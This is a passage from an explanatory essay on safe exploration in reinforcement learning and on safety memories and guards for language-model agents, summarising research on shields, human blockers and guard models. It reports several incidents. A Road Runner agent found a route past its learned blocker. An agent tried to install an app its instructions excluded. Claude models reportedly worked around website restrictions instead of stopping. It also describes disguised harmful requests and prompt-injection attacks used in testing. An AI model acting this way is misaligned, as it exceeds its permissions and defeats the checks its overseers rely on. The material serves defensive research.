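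Many states in this simulation look safe but are dead ends. When the turbine's fuel is at 0.9 and its humming is at 3, the reward is about 2.9. If the controller cuts fuel at every step from there, the next three rewards are 1.9, 0.0 and −3.6. Humming grows faster than the controller can reduce fuel, and the other actions make it worse.

Hans and colleagues keep the agent out of such states with a backup policy and a safety function. The backup policy leads the turbine back to safety, and a plant's existing controller can serve as one. The safety function estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took a given action and then followed the backup policy. The agent explores level by level, trying every action that seems safe in states near the start before it moves further out.

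In two experiments, the agent explored large parts of the safely reachable area without any damage. In one of them, it learned its backup policy from only 324 recorded steps and explored less than in the other, because a weaker backup policy makes more actions look dangerous. The data from either experiment was still enough for a learning algorithm to match the best possible average reward of 1.166.

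### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. Its example is a novice pilot who keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely if the motor stops. An exploring policy is safe at level $\delta$ if, when the operator recalls the agent at a random moment, some return policy brings it home with probability at least $\delta$. Deciding whether an exploring policy that is safe at level $\delta$ exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all large problems. The paper's algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easy to compute but can rule out some safe exploration.

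They also object to defining safety by a list of states or actions, and this objection applies to any forbidden-state memory. Suppose the robot falls with probability 0.1 each time it passes along the edge of the stairs, and $\delta$ is 0.8. It survives two passes with probability 0.81 and three with 0.73, so it may go out and back once but must not pass a third time. A table entry for the edge either blocks every pass or allows all of them. The designer can fix this by including the number of earlier passes in the state, though this makes the table larger.

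In another example from the paper, the agent knows that one of two routes leads back from a state, but not which one. Entering that state is unsafe because the agent might choose the wrong route.

SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, expands a list of permitted states. The agent may visit a state only if the state itself is safe, the agent can reach it from the permitted area, and it can return through safe states. To judge states it has not visited, the agent measures a safety score that changes only gradually from place to place. It counts a state $s$ as safe if, for some state $s'$ already on the list,

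$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge b.$$

Here $l(s')$ is the lowest plausible score at $s'$, $L$ is the most the score can change per unit of distance $d$, and $b$ is the lowest safe score. If the robot measures a clearance of 40 cm with an error of up to 5 cm, clearance changes by at most 10 cm per cell, and 10 cm is the lowest safe clearance, every cell up to two cells away is safe.

A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, predicts the score at unvisited states and how uncertain each prediction is. The agent always takes its next measurement at the most uncertain permitted state that could enlarge the list. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a small measurement tolerance. The proof assumes that moves have no random outcomes and that the agent knows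 where each one leads.

In a test on real elevation data from Mars, SafeMDP guided a simulated rover through an area of 120 by 70 metres, with a hill that the rover could not climb and a crater that it could not leave. The rover explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe move. A version that did not check whether the rover could return soon got stuck. A version without the safety limit drove into the crater and attempted an unsafe move, as did a rover that moved at random. A version that measured uncertain places without checking whether they would enlarge the list of safe places stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

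The theorem does not cover this experiment because Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires. They aimed for safety at each round instead of over the whole run. The wider intervals would have made the rover more cautious.

### Shields computed before the first step

If designers have a complete model, they can calculate $h(s,a)$, the smallest achievable probability of harm after each action, and block every action above a threshold before the agent takes its first step. They therefore don't need to expand anything. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) provides software that does this and passes the result to the learning algorithm as an action mask. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the mask allows only the least dangerous one.

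In one grid world, the agent walks over slippery tiles beside lava. With the shield's threshold at 0.01 or 0.001, the agent learned quickly and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In a second grid world, an opponent patrols the route, and the shield allowed no risk even if the opponent made the worst possible moves. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture effectively.

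This requires a model of the problem. The software can translate Pranger and Könighofer's own grid worlds automatically, but the designer has to write the model for other problems. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the robot's delivery schedule. The software lists every state individually, which limits it to small problems.

### Shields from estimated probabilities

Designers often know what can happen but not how likely it is. They can estimate the probabilities from trials, but treating the estimates as exact is dangerous. If the robot makes a move ten times without falling, the estimated risk is 0, yet a standard 95% confidence interval extends to 31%. After 20,000 trials without a fall, it extends to only 0.02%.

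Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield from these intervals and assume the worst probabilities within them. They prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows keeps the chance of a violation within the designer's limit, both during and after training. In their experiments, they set the confidence that all the intervals contain the true probabilities at 95%. The shield also allows any policy that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals.

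They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair in three small environments. With few samples, the agents earned less reward, and in one version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide to build any shield that met the safety limit. As samples increased, the agents earned nearly as much reward as they did with a shield built from the true model. Shields built from simple estimates often failed to meet the limit at small and medium sample sizes. The measured violation rates are rough because each comes from three runs of 15 test episodes.

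To collect the samples, the method has to take every action in every state, including driving off the stairs. This is harmless in a simulator, which these experiments used, but on a real robot it would cause the accidents the shield is meant to prevent.

### Tightening the shield during learning

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) collect the data while the agent learns its task. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. Every 1,000 episodes, the algorithm updates its estimates and computes a new shield, which normally allows an action only if the risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%.

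Like any ban, this shield can keep the agent from gathering the evidence that would correct it, because it cannot distinguish dangerous actions from ones the agent has hardly tried. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent's random moves, 5% of the total, bypass the shield. This lets the agent discover which actions were wrongly blocked, but it also causes some first accidents.

The final policies were unsafe in 0% to 8.3% of episodes across five environments. Without a shield, the figure was 40.1% in Crossroads, where one of two roads is profitable but risky, and 99.2% in Gravity, where the agent collects rewards near a well that pulls it in. The 8.3% came from an aircraft collision-avoidance task. It exceeds the 5% limit partly because the limit applies separately in each state, without counting the risks the agent has already taken. The default estimation method also has no guarantee.

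How far ahead the shield looks matters a great deal, much as the fear radius does in Intrinsic Fear.

| Steps ahead | Unsafe episodes, Crossroads | Unsafe episodes, Gravity | Reward, Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

Both roads in Crossroads take 100 steps, and the profitable one carries a small risk at each step that adds up. A shield that looks 50 steps ahead accounts for too little of that risk to block the road, so agents with it were no safer than agents without a shield. In Gravity, every increase in safety reduced reward.

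Updating the shield more often did not reliably help either. When the algorithm updated it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the share of unsafe episodes in the aircraft task rose from 8.3% to 12.9%. In Gravity, the share fell from 3.9% to zero, but the agent then earned a negative reward.

### Shields based on recovery

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies, one for the task and a backup trained only for safety. Before each step, the shield estimates the probability of harm if the agent takes its proposed action and follows the backup policy from then on. If this exceeds the risk allowed for that step, the backup policy acts instead. The allowances for all steps add up to the total risk the designer accepts, so unlike Brorholt and colleagues' shield, this one limits the risk over a whole run. With a total of 5% and 100 steps, an equal split allows 0.05% per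 step.

The guarantee depends on what the agent knows at the start:

- If it knows all the transition probabilities, it stays within the limit from the first step.
- If it estimates them from experience, the guarantee applies only after it has tried every action in every state a certain number of times.
- If it learns the risk directly, without a model, the guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

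The number of trials in the second case can be enormous. It grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps within which harm shows itself, $\epsilon'$ the tolerated error in risk and $\delta$ the chance that the estimate fails. For 100 states, 4 actions, $H = 10$, $\epsilon' = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 900 million trials per state-action pair, before a constant factor. They include trials of the forbidden pairs, so the agent would have had every possible accident many times over before the guarantee began.

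In practice the method needs far less data than that. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the versions without prior knowledge reached the required safety by the end of training in nearly all of their small test environments. With the probabilities known, the agent met the target on three of four tasks and reached 0.951 instead of 0.96 on the fourth, a shortfall equal to the reported margin of error. It also earned more on all four tasks than an existing shield with similar guarantees. But only the version with known probabilities offers any assurance at the start, which matters for a robot that must not have even one accident.

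### A human who blocks

A human overseer can recognise dangers that nobody has written into a model. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, two of the researchers watched slowed-down Atari games for about four and a half hours per game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and penalised the agent. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

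In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents with oversight played well and never caused a catastrophe, while agents without it caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder. The player is a bird chased by a coyote, and losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. The death rate fell from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames but did not reach zero.

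An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed badly. If the agent dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

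Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. The Blocker might have improved sooner if it had kept learning from the deaths it missed, as a forbidden-state memory does. Stopping the recording once the human leaves is risky, because an agent that gains from an accident keeps searching for one the classifier doesn't recognise.

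### The cost of watching

The human's working time is roughly

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time needed to judge one frame, $\rho$ the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, and $N$ the number of attempts the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per frame and the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 frames. The Blocker needed 120 examples, which gives about 4.4 hours.

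A more careful agent makes this worse. After learning to avoid the forbidden zone, the Pong agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days of continuous watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that this would require at least a year of oversight. They suggest using agents that seek out danger at first, while the human is there to block them.

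The method also works only if the world is slow enough for a human to react and accidents can still be avoided at the last moment. All three games met the second condition by design. But if the delivery robot has weak brakes and is already rolling down a ramp when a human first notices it, the human can't save it.

### Asking for help

A robot that calls a human only when it needs help takes up much less of that person's time. Xie and colleagues' robots worked this way, but they called only once they were stuck, after the irreversible step. To prevent a first accident, a robot must ask before it takes that step.

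Saunders and colleagues suggest that the human could take breaks while the agent is in familiar states and return when it approaches new ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human would watch whenever the agent is about to enter a new room. If the agent can wait, it can hold back an unfamiliar action until someone has judged it. In both cases, the rule for calling the human must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

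On a grid, a lookup table is enough to satisfy this requirement. The robot asks about every state-action pair it has no answer for and stores the answer, so it never asks the same question twice. A building with 100 cells and four moves per cell produces at most 400 questions. At the Pong overseer's pace of 0.8 seconds per question, answering them all takes about five minutes.

With continuous measurements, the robot needs a measure of similarity to decide when to ask. If the measure is too narrow, the robot asks constantly. If it is too broad, the robot treats the top of an unfamiliar staircase as ordinary floor and drives on without asking, so the human has no chance to prevent the fall.

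People also misjudge danger, as Coco's remote operator did at the bus shelter in Chicago.

### Having the accident in a simulator

The agent can also have its first accidents in a simulator, where they do no damage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) first trains a backup policy to dodge obstacles from arbitrary starting positions. When the robot later learns other tasks, the backup policy helps estimate the risk of a collision and provides an alternative action if the risk is too high. A simulator suits this training because it can start the robot a moment before a collision as often as necessary.

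A forbidden-state memory can also be filled in simulation. The robot falls down simulated stairs, the program traces each fall back to the decision that should be forbidden, and the real robot starts with the finished table. The table is only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulated robot brakes within 20 cm and the real one needs 30 cm, the table misses every position between 20 and 30 cm from the edge. If the real brakes are better than the simulated ones, the table falsely blocks safe positions. A designer who prefers false blocks to missed positions can deliberately simulate weak brakes.

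Hazards involving people are harder to simulate. Saunders and colleagues point out that these hazards are often the most safety-critical, and that an accurate simulation would have to predict how people respond to the agent. A simulated corridor can include a staircase with the right dimensions, but it probably won't reproduce how a visitor might step the wrong way when trying to avoid the agent.

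Some entries don't require a simulated accident. A designer can use a floor plan to list every position and heading that leads over an edge, and mark driving forward there as forbidden. An agent that has learned how the world works from safe experience could make similar predictions itself. Saunders and colleagues compare this to how chemists avoid certain substances even if no human has ever been exposed to them.

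### A forbidden list and a permitted list on the same grid

A small floor plan makes the two defaults easy to compare. A corridor three cells long and one cell wide joins two rooms of 25 cells each. It has a wall on one side and an unguarded drop along the other. The robot starts in the first room and moves one cell at a time in four directions. It can see walls, and it always ends up where it steers. The plan has 53 safe cells and three forbidden pairs, each a corridor cell and the sideways move from it over the drop.

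A robot that starts with an empty forbidden-state memory tries every move that has no entry. If someone repairs or replaces it after each fall, it reaches all 53 cells and falls three times.

A robot with a permitted list needs a sensor, which here shows the number of moves to the nearest drop. The drop itself would read 0, and the reading can change by at most 1 per move. Every cell in the first room reads 2 or more, so its neighbours must read at least 1. The robot can therefore safely explore the whole room and the first corridor cell, where the sensor reads 1. It cannot rule out a reading of 0 in the next corridor cell, so it stops. It has reached 26 cells without a fall, but it will never see the second room.

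The robot can use both lists if it treats every pair as permitted, forbidden or unknown, and asks an operator about the unknown ones. In each corridor cell it asks two questions, one about continuing and one about moving sideways. Three answers go into the permitted list and three into the forbidden list. At the entrance to the second room, the sensor reads 2 again and the robot can explore the rest without help.

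| Method | Falls | Safe cells reached | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden list, empty at the start | 3 | 53 | A way to recognise a fall, and repairs |
| Permitted list | 0 | 26 | A safe start, an exact sensor and a limit on how fast its reading changes |
| Both lists and an operator | 0 | 53 | The same, plus six correct answers |
| Forbidden list from a floor plan | 0 | 53 | A correct and complete plan |

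A wrong entry in the forbidden list blocks the robot unnecessarily, while a wrong entry in the permitted list can cause a fall. Deleting entries from the forbidden list to save space is dangerous because the robot may repeat an old accident, but deleting them from the permitted list only makes it ask again. A Bloom filter sometimes reports a match for an entry nobody stored, which is tolerable for a forbidden list but makes it unsuitable for a permitted one, where a false match could send the robot over the edge.

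When the lists disagree, the forbidden list should take priority. If the operator wrongly approves one of the sideways moves, the robot falls once, and the new forbidden entry overrides the approval for every robot that uses the same lists.

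## Safety memories in language-model agents

The corridor lists work because the robot can name every cell and every move. A language-model agent usually has no complete list of its states and actions. It is a program in which a large language model reads a task, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it has finished. A tool is a function that does something like send an email, delete a file or steer a robot. The agent's state is all the text it has received so far, and its action is a tool call whose details it writes as text.

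Suppose office staff use such an agent to arrange the robot's deliveries, and it emails the salary list to an outside courier. An exact table would store the whole conversation and the email, but this entry would almost never match again because the next request would have different names, dates and wording. A safety memory instead stores text about past unsafe actions, such as "the agent sent salary data to someone outside the company", and the program retrieves that text before the agent acts in a similar situation.

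### Matching by meaning

To find relevant entries, most systems use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program compares the vector $u$ of the current situation with the vector $v$ of each entry by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

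which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It then retrieves the few entries with the highest scores.

This resembles the radius around a stored accident, and the designer again has to balance false blocks against missed dangers. The balance is harder to strike with text, because two requests can be very similar in topic but differ in danger. "Send the salary list to payroll" and "send the salary list to the courier" have nearly the same wording, so an entry about the courier is close to both, and no radius reliably separates them.

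### Advice in the prompt and rules in code

Once the program has found an entry, it can add the entry to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. This makes the unsafe action less likely but not impossible. If the model has an independent 95% chance of following the entry in each relevant case, the chance of at least one violation in 100 such cases is 99.4%.

The program can also check each tool call in ordinary code and refuse to run those that break a rule. This works much like an action mask in reinforcement learning, except that the model may still propose the call. For example, a rule against emailing files from the payroll folder to outside addresses holds whatever the prompt contains. But code can enforce only rules that somebody can state exactly, which excludes a rule against revealing more than the recipient needs to know.

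Many systems therefore add a guard, a second model that reads the task or the proposed action and answers "allow" or "refuse". The stored entries go into the guard's prompt. Code enforces the guard's answer, so the agent cannot overrule a refusal. However, the guard can miss a relevant entry and allow the agent to repeat a recorded mistake.

### From a broken vase to a blocked command

*Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences* (Zhao, Du and An, 2026) describes a memory for robots that receive their commands from a language model. When a command causes harm, the system stores an episode that records the command, the scene, the harm and the time. In the paper's example, the robot pushes a vase and the vase breaks. The system later condenses recurring episodes into general rules, each with a pattern, a response and a confidence value. One rule, with a confidence of 0.92, blocks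 pushing anything fragile.

Later, the model proposes pushing a glass vase. The system compares the command and the scene with its records, using a graph of the objects in the scene and CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. The match scores 0.91, so the system blocks the command before the robot moves and prompts the model for another. The model then proposes driving around the vase.

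Zhao and colleagues tested this in 50 scenarios with a Jackal, a small wheeled robot. The memory started with ten recorded violations.

| Method | Safe | Task completed | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety system | 52% | 98% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 78% | 89% | 11% |
| Episodic memory | 94% | 97% | 3% |

Without a safety system, the robot completed nearly every task but was safe in only about half of them, so at least 46% of its runs completed the task while doing something unsafe. Running the robot without a safety system would have ranked first among the three methods if they were measured by task completion alone.

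If each scenario ran once, the memory was safe in 47 scenarios and the fixed rules in 39. This eight-scenario lead depends a good deal on how the fixed rules were written and how closely the scenarios resemble the ten seed violations. Zhao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. They report that the memory condensed 78 episodes into 12 rules over 200 interactions. An operator can check 12 rules more easily than 78 episodes, but a mistake in a rule affects many more commands than a mistake in an episode.

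### How much evidence a rule needs

An office agent's oversharing is harder to recognize than a broken vase, because whether it shared too much often depends on local norms. The operator may hear of a mistake only if somebody complains. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety memory designed for this situation. Users occasionally report the guard's wrong decisions, and the memory learns from these reports while the guard itself stays fixed.

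At the end of each day, a stronger model turns the new reports into at most three broad rules, and a program merges rules with similar meanings. Some rules are permissive, such as one that allows people in confidential roles to share public information like event schedules.

The program also looks for groups of similar requests in which some deserved an "allow" and others a "refuse". For each group, it writes local rules for telling the safe requests from the dangerous ones. In one group, somebody mentions that a friend attended a lecture. These requests were mostly acceptable if the friend had gone to a public lecture or an interfaith dialogue, and mostly unacceptable if the event belonged to a fringe group with radical beliefs.

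Suppose the guard lets an employee send a client's insurance details to a colleague who has no need for them, and a user reports it. That evening, the program compares the case with similar ones in which coworkers were right to share information, and writes one local rule for when sharing is wrong and another for when it is acceptable. When a similar request arrives, the guard's prompt includes these rules, and the guard must state whether each one applies before it decides. It can then refuse to pass on the insurance details and still allow ordinary messages between coworkers.

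A broad rule reaches the guard's prompt only after it has passed a confidence gate. For each rule, the program counts $s$ confirmations and $c$ contradictions. It treats the rule's true accuracy $\theta$ as an unknown number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at first. After the counts, the probabilities follow a beta distribution:

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+c).$$

The rule's confidence is the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that $\theta$ exceeds with probability 95%. If there are no contradictions, the probability that $\theta$ is at most $x$ is $x^{s+1}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

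$$\text{confidence} = 0.05^{1/(s+1)}.$$

| Confirmations, no contradictions | Confidence | Above the threshold of 0.55? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | no |
| 1 | 0.22 | no |
| 2 | 0.37 | no |
| 3 | 0.47 | no |
| 4 | 0.549 | no |
| 5 | 0.61 | yes |
| 10 | 0.76 | yes |

A simple success rate would be 100% in every row after the first, so a rule with one confirmation would score the same as a rule with ten. Contradictions raise the number of confirmations a rule needs, to about seven with one contradiction and about fifteen with five.

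If a rule passes, the probability that its accuracy is below 0.55 is at most 5%, which guarantees only that its expected error rate is at most 0.45 + 0.05, or 50%. The expected error rate is usually much lower; for example, it is one in seven after five confirmations and no contradictions.

The counts are a weaker point, because a new rule starts with counts from all the mistakes reported that day, including those on unrelated subjects. A report counts as a confirmation if its correct answer, "allow" or "refuse", is the one the rule recommends. Suppose the guard wrongly refused eight requests in one day and wrongly allowed one. Every new rule that permits something then starts with eight confirmations and one contradiction and passes the gate immediately, even if only one report concerned its subject, while a new rule that forbids something starts with the reverse and stays out of the prompt.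 If harmful mistakes are the rarer kind, the gate delays the rules that would prevent them.

The guard doesn't use a rule that fails the gate, so the rule gains evidence only when later reports lead to a similar one. Local rules skip the gate because they are meant to show the guard that similar cases had different answers. The prompt includes their counts, and the guard decides how much weight to give them.

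### When a fifth of the reports are wrong

Kim and colleagues tested the memory on two collections of privacy cases and on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for tool-using agents. The guard judged 50 or 60 requests on each simulated day, and the memory received the correct answer only when the guard made a mistake. After five or ten days, the guard judged cases it had never seen. In a second version, some of the answers given to the memory were deliberately wrong.

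The table gives the macro-F1 score, which averages the guard's performance on requests it should allow and requests it should refuse. A perfect guard scores 1.

| Memory | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Safety checklist (AGrail) | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
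| Broad and local rules with a gate (LiSA) | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules worked well when the reports were correct but lost most of their advantage when a fifth of them were wrong. A broad rule based on a wrong report can make the guard misjudge many later requests, while a wrongly labelled case affects only requests that resemble it.

When all reports were correct, removing the gate barely changed LiSA's average score, which fell from 0.962 to 0.959, but results varied about twice as much between runs. Removing the local rules had a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.931. The gate mattered much more when 20% of reports were wrong. Without it, the score fell to 0.854, about the same as with broad rules alone, and a gate that used the simple success rate reached only 0.883.

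The wrong answers in this test were independent. In a real office, five people may share a mistaken belief about a policy, and their five matching reports would be enough to pass the gate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports can be systematically wrong.

The model that writes the rules matters about as much as the quality of the reports. When Kim and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in this role with the smaller model that also served as the guard, the score fell to 0.915, even though every report was correct. They recommend using a strong model to write the rules, since it runs only when reports arrive and its rules influence many later decisions.

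### Choosing which part to change

LiSA can only change the advice its guard receives. Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, use failures to edit both advice and enforced rules. They work on the agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and divide its safety functions into four parts:

- The system prompt gives the agent general instructions, such as treating the output of tools as data and not as orders.
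- The safety memory describes failures that persisted after two rounds of repairs or came back later.
- The rule bank links conditions to responses, such as allowing, warning or blocking.
- The tool policy checks tool calls, their results and the agent's final answer.

The agent reads the system prompt and the safety memory as text and may ignore them, but the rule bank and the tool policy can stop an action.

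In each round, the agent attempts the same 15 tasks twice without an attack and twice under each of five attacks, for a total of 180 runs. GPT-5.5 examines each failure and records the type of harm, how the danger reached the agent and what the agent did wrong. It then picks the part to repair and proposes a limited edit. The new version replaces the old one only if it is safer and completes at least as many tasks. Over 20 rounds, SHE accepted five updates.

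In one failure, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app onto a phone. The agent was supposed to recommend apps and leave the installation to the user. Instead, it searched for apps, opened the app store and tried to install one. A general rule against high-impact actions blocked the installation, but the agent had already begun the forbidden task.

In round 17, SHE added one rule that recognises requests to install or buy apps and allows recommendations, and another that blocks the agent from acquiring apps through the store. It also added a check to the tool policy that corrects any false claim to have installed something. The agent then recommended apps and pointed to the official store without calling any tool. The entry correctly reflects the designers' safety target, but that target is debatable because not every user would welcome this behaviour. The person in the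 example had asked for the app to be installed.

Qu and colleagues then tested the result on 185 other tasks from the same benchmark. For each of the last four rows, they restored one part to its original state and kept the other three as SHE had left them.

| Harness | Unsafe without an attack | Successful attacks | Useful under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 42.9% | 34.6% | 38.7% |
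| SafeHarness, an existing fixed design | 42.8% | 17.1% | 31.6% |
| SHE before learning | 25.7% | 8.6% | 33.5% |
| SHE after learning | 19.8% | 5.5% | 47.6% |
| Original safety memory restored | 26.4% | 7.7% | 40.7% |
| Original tool policy restored | 23.0% | 7.3% | 47.0% |
| Original system prompt restored | 19.8% | 7.0% | 44.9% |
| Original rule bank restored | 19.8% | 6.4% | 47.2% |

The starting design accounts for 26 of the 29 percentage points by which attacks fell. Learning had a larger effect on usefulness, which rose by 14 points and ended up higher than with no protection.

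Restoring the original safety memory worsened the results most in every column, which is surprising because the memory only provides advice. One likely reason is that SHE adds a memory entry only when other repairs have failed, so the memory contains the hardest cases. The harness kept its enforced rules in this test, so the result doesn't show that advice alone would be enough. The differences are fairly small in absolute terms. With 185 tasks and five attacks on each, 5.5% is about 51 successful attacks and 7.7% is about 71, based on one run per task and attack.

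GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and graded these runs, so the grading could have favoured edits that suit its own judgement. A second test, on AgentHarm, reduces this concern because it used GPT-4o as the judge. With no further learning, the average harm score fell from 51.9% without protection to 19.8% with the starting harness and 9.8% with the learned one. In the same three conditions, the agent refused 33.5%, 78.4% and 86.4% of the harmful tasks.

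### Learning from tasks that come only once

SHE practised on the same 15 tasks in every round, whereas an agent in use rarely gets the same task twice. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted SHE to a stream of 1,024 tasks that each appeared once, and let it update its harness after every task. SHE had unsafe outcomes on 28.8% of the first 512 tasks and 24.1% of the whole stream, which implies about 19.4% for the second half. The unsafe rates of two fixed systems hardly changed between the halves, so SHE's improvement probably came from learning and not from easier tasks.

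Cheng and colleagues' own system had unsafe outcomes in 14.0% of the tasks and completed 76.1%, compared with 63.9% completed by SHE. Like SHE, it rewrites its prompt, memory and policies after each task, but it also trains its guard on the accumulated cases, penalising a missed danger more heavily than a false block. Without this training, 18.0% of the tasks had unsafe outcomes.

Combining written memory with training resembles combining a table with a classifier. A written entry can affect the next task, and an operator can read or delete it. Training takes longer and produces nothing an operator can inspect, but it avoids the redundant and conflicting entries that Cheng and colleagues expect as a written memory grows.

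### Recording what is allowed

A memory entry that describes only a forbidden action can make a guard refuse anything similar. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead writes each entry from a pair of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and includes the conditions for refusing and for allowing. For example, under an entry about weapons, the guard refuses requests that use fiction or research as a pretext for obtaining working instructions, but allows brainstorming about protective measures, which uses much of the same vocabulary. For agents with tools, the entry also describes the type of action and the condition under which it remains safe.

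When a task arrives, the program retrieves the closest entries, a language model discards those that don't apply, and the guard uses the rest to decide. Choi and colleagues evaluated several guards on 176 harmful AgentHarm tasks and 176 harmless counterparts, using six methods to disguise the harmful ones. The table shows the results for rewriting requests in persuasive language, the method that defeated Membrane most often.

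| Guard | Harmful tasks let through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| TrustAgent (fixed instructions) | 5.7% | 85.2% |
| GuardAgent (one-sided memory) | 35.8% | 52.3% |
| AGrail (one-sided memory) | 55.7% | 29.0% |
| Membrane (paired memory) | 53.2% | 14.0% |

Membrane still let through more than half of these harmful tasks. Its advantage is that it blocks fewer harmless tasks, which matters most where harmful tasks are rare. If ten tasks in 1,000 are harmful, then at the rates above GuardAgent would stop about six of them and refuse about 518 harmless tasks, while Membrane would stop about five and refuse about 139. Staff would probably switch off a guard that refused half their work.

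An experiment that removed the conditions for refusing or allowing a task from the entries shows the same trade-off. Averaged over all the AgentHarm tests, the share of harmful tasks let through fell from 25.9% to 19.4%, but the share of harmless tasks refused rose from 6.3% to 20.5%.

Membrane can also keep learning while in use. Choi and colleagues built a memory without examples of persuasive rewriting and then gave the guard a stream of them. By the end, the guard let through 34.5% of the harmful tasks, compared with 73.9% for the same memory without further learning. Refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. The benchmark supplied a harmless counterpart for every harmful task in the stream. In ordinary use, a person or another model would have to write one after each incident.

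SHE's safety memory uses paired entries too, with blocked and allowed cases for each topic. Pairing also makes review easier, because an operator who suspects a false block can compare the refused request with the allowed cases.

### Penalising a return to the same observation

The memories described so far record harm. Dupty, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalise repetition instead. They noticed that language-model agents often repeat a failed action until they run out of steps. During training, their program keeps a list of every observation in the current episode. If the text after an action exactly matches one on the list, the agent receives a penalty, $\gamma$, equal to one fortieth of the reward for completing the task.

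In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the penalty for repetition also discourages impossible actions in general. An impossible action, such as taking an object that isn't there, changes nothing and produces a standard failure message. The first such message in an episode carries no penalty. After that, the agent is penalized for every impossible action, even one it has never tried, because the message is already on the list.

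Dupty and colleagues trained two small language models in the same way, except that only one received the penalty. After 100 training steps, 37.0% of observations were repeats with the penalty, compared with 59.3% without it. The number of impossible actions after the first in each episode was 4.7 with the penalty and 9.9 without it. With longer training, the penalised agent completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO, an existing training method.

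The two fully trained agents chose possible actions about equally often. The penalised agent was better at avoiding repeated failures, but not at avoiding a first one. The effect was much weaker in WebShop, where the share of repeated actions fell only from 43.3% to 40.8%.

This is not yet a memory of unsafe states, because the list is emptied at the start of each episode and any lasting lesson is in the model's weights. The penalty also doesn't depend on how dangerous a state is. An agent is penalized for returning to a harmless corridor but not for its first visit to the top of the stairs.

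A designer could adapt the method by giving the same refusal message for every blocked tool call. The agent would then learn to avoid blocked calls after the first. But it could avoid the penalty by taking any other action that produces a new observation, including one that leads to the same harm.

### Naming the outcome instead of the action

Agents already do something similar without such a penalty. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that when a model could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

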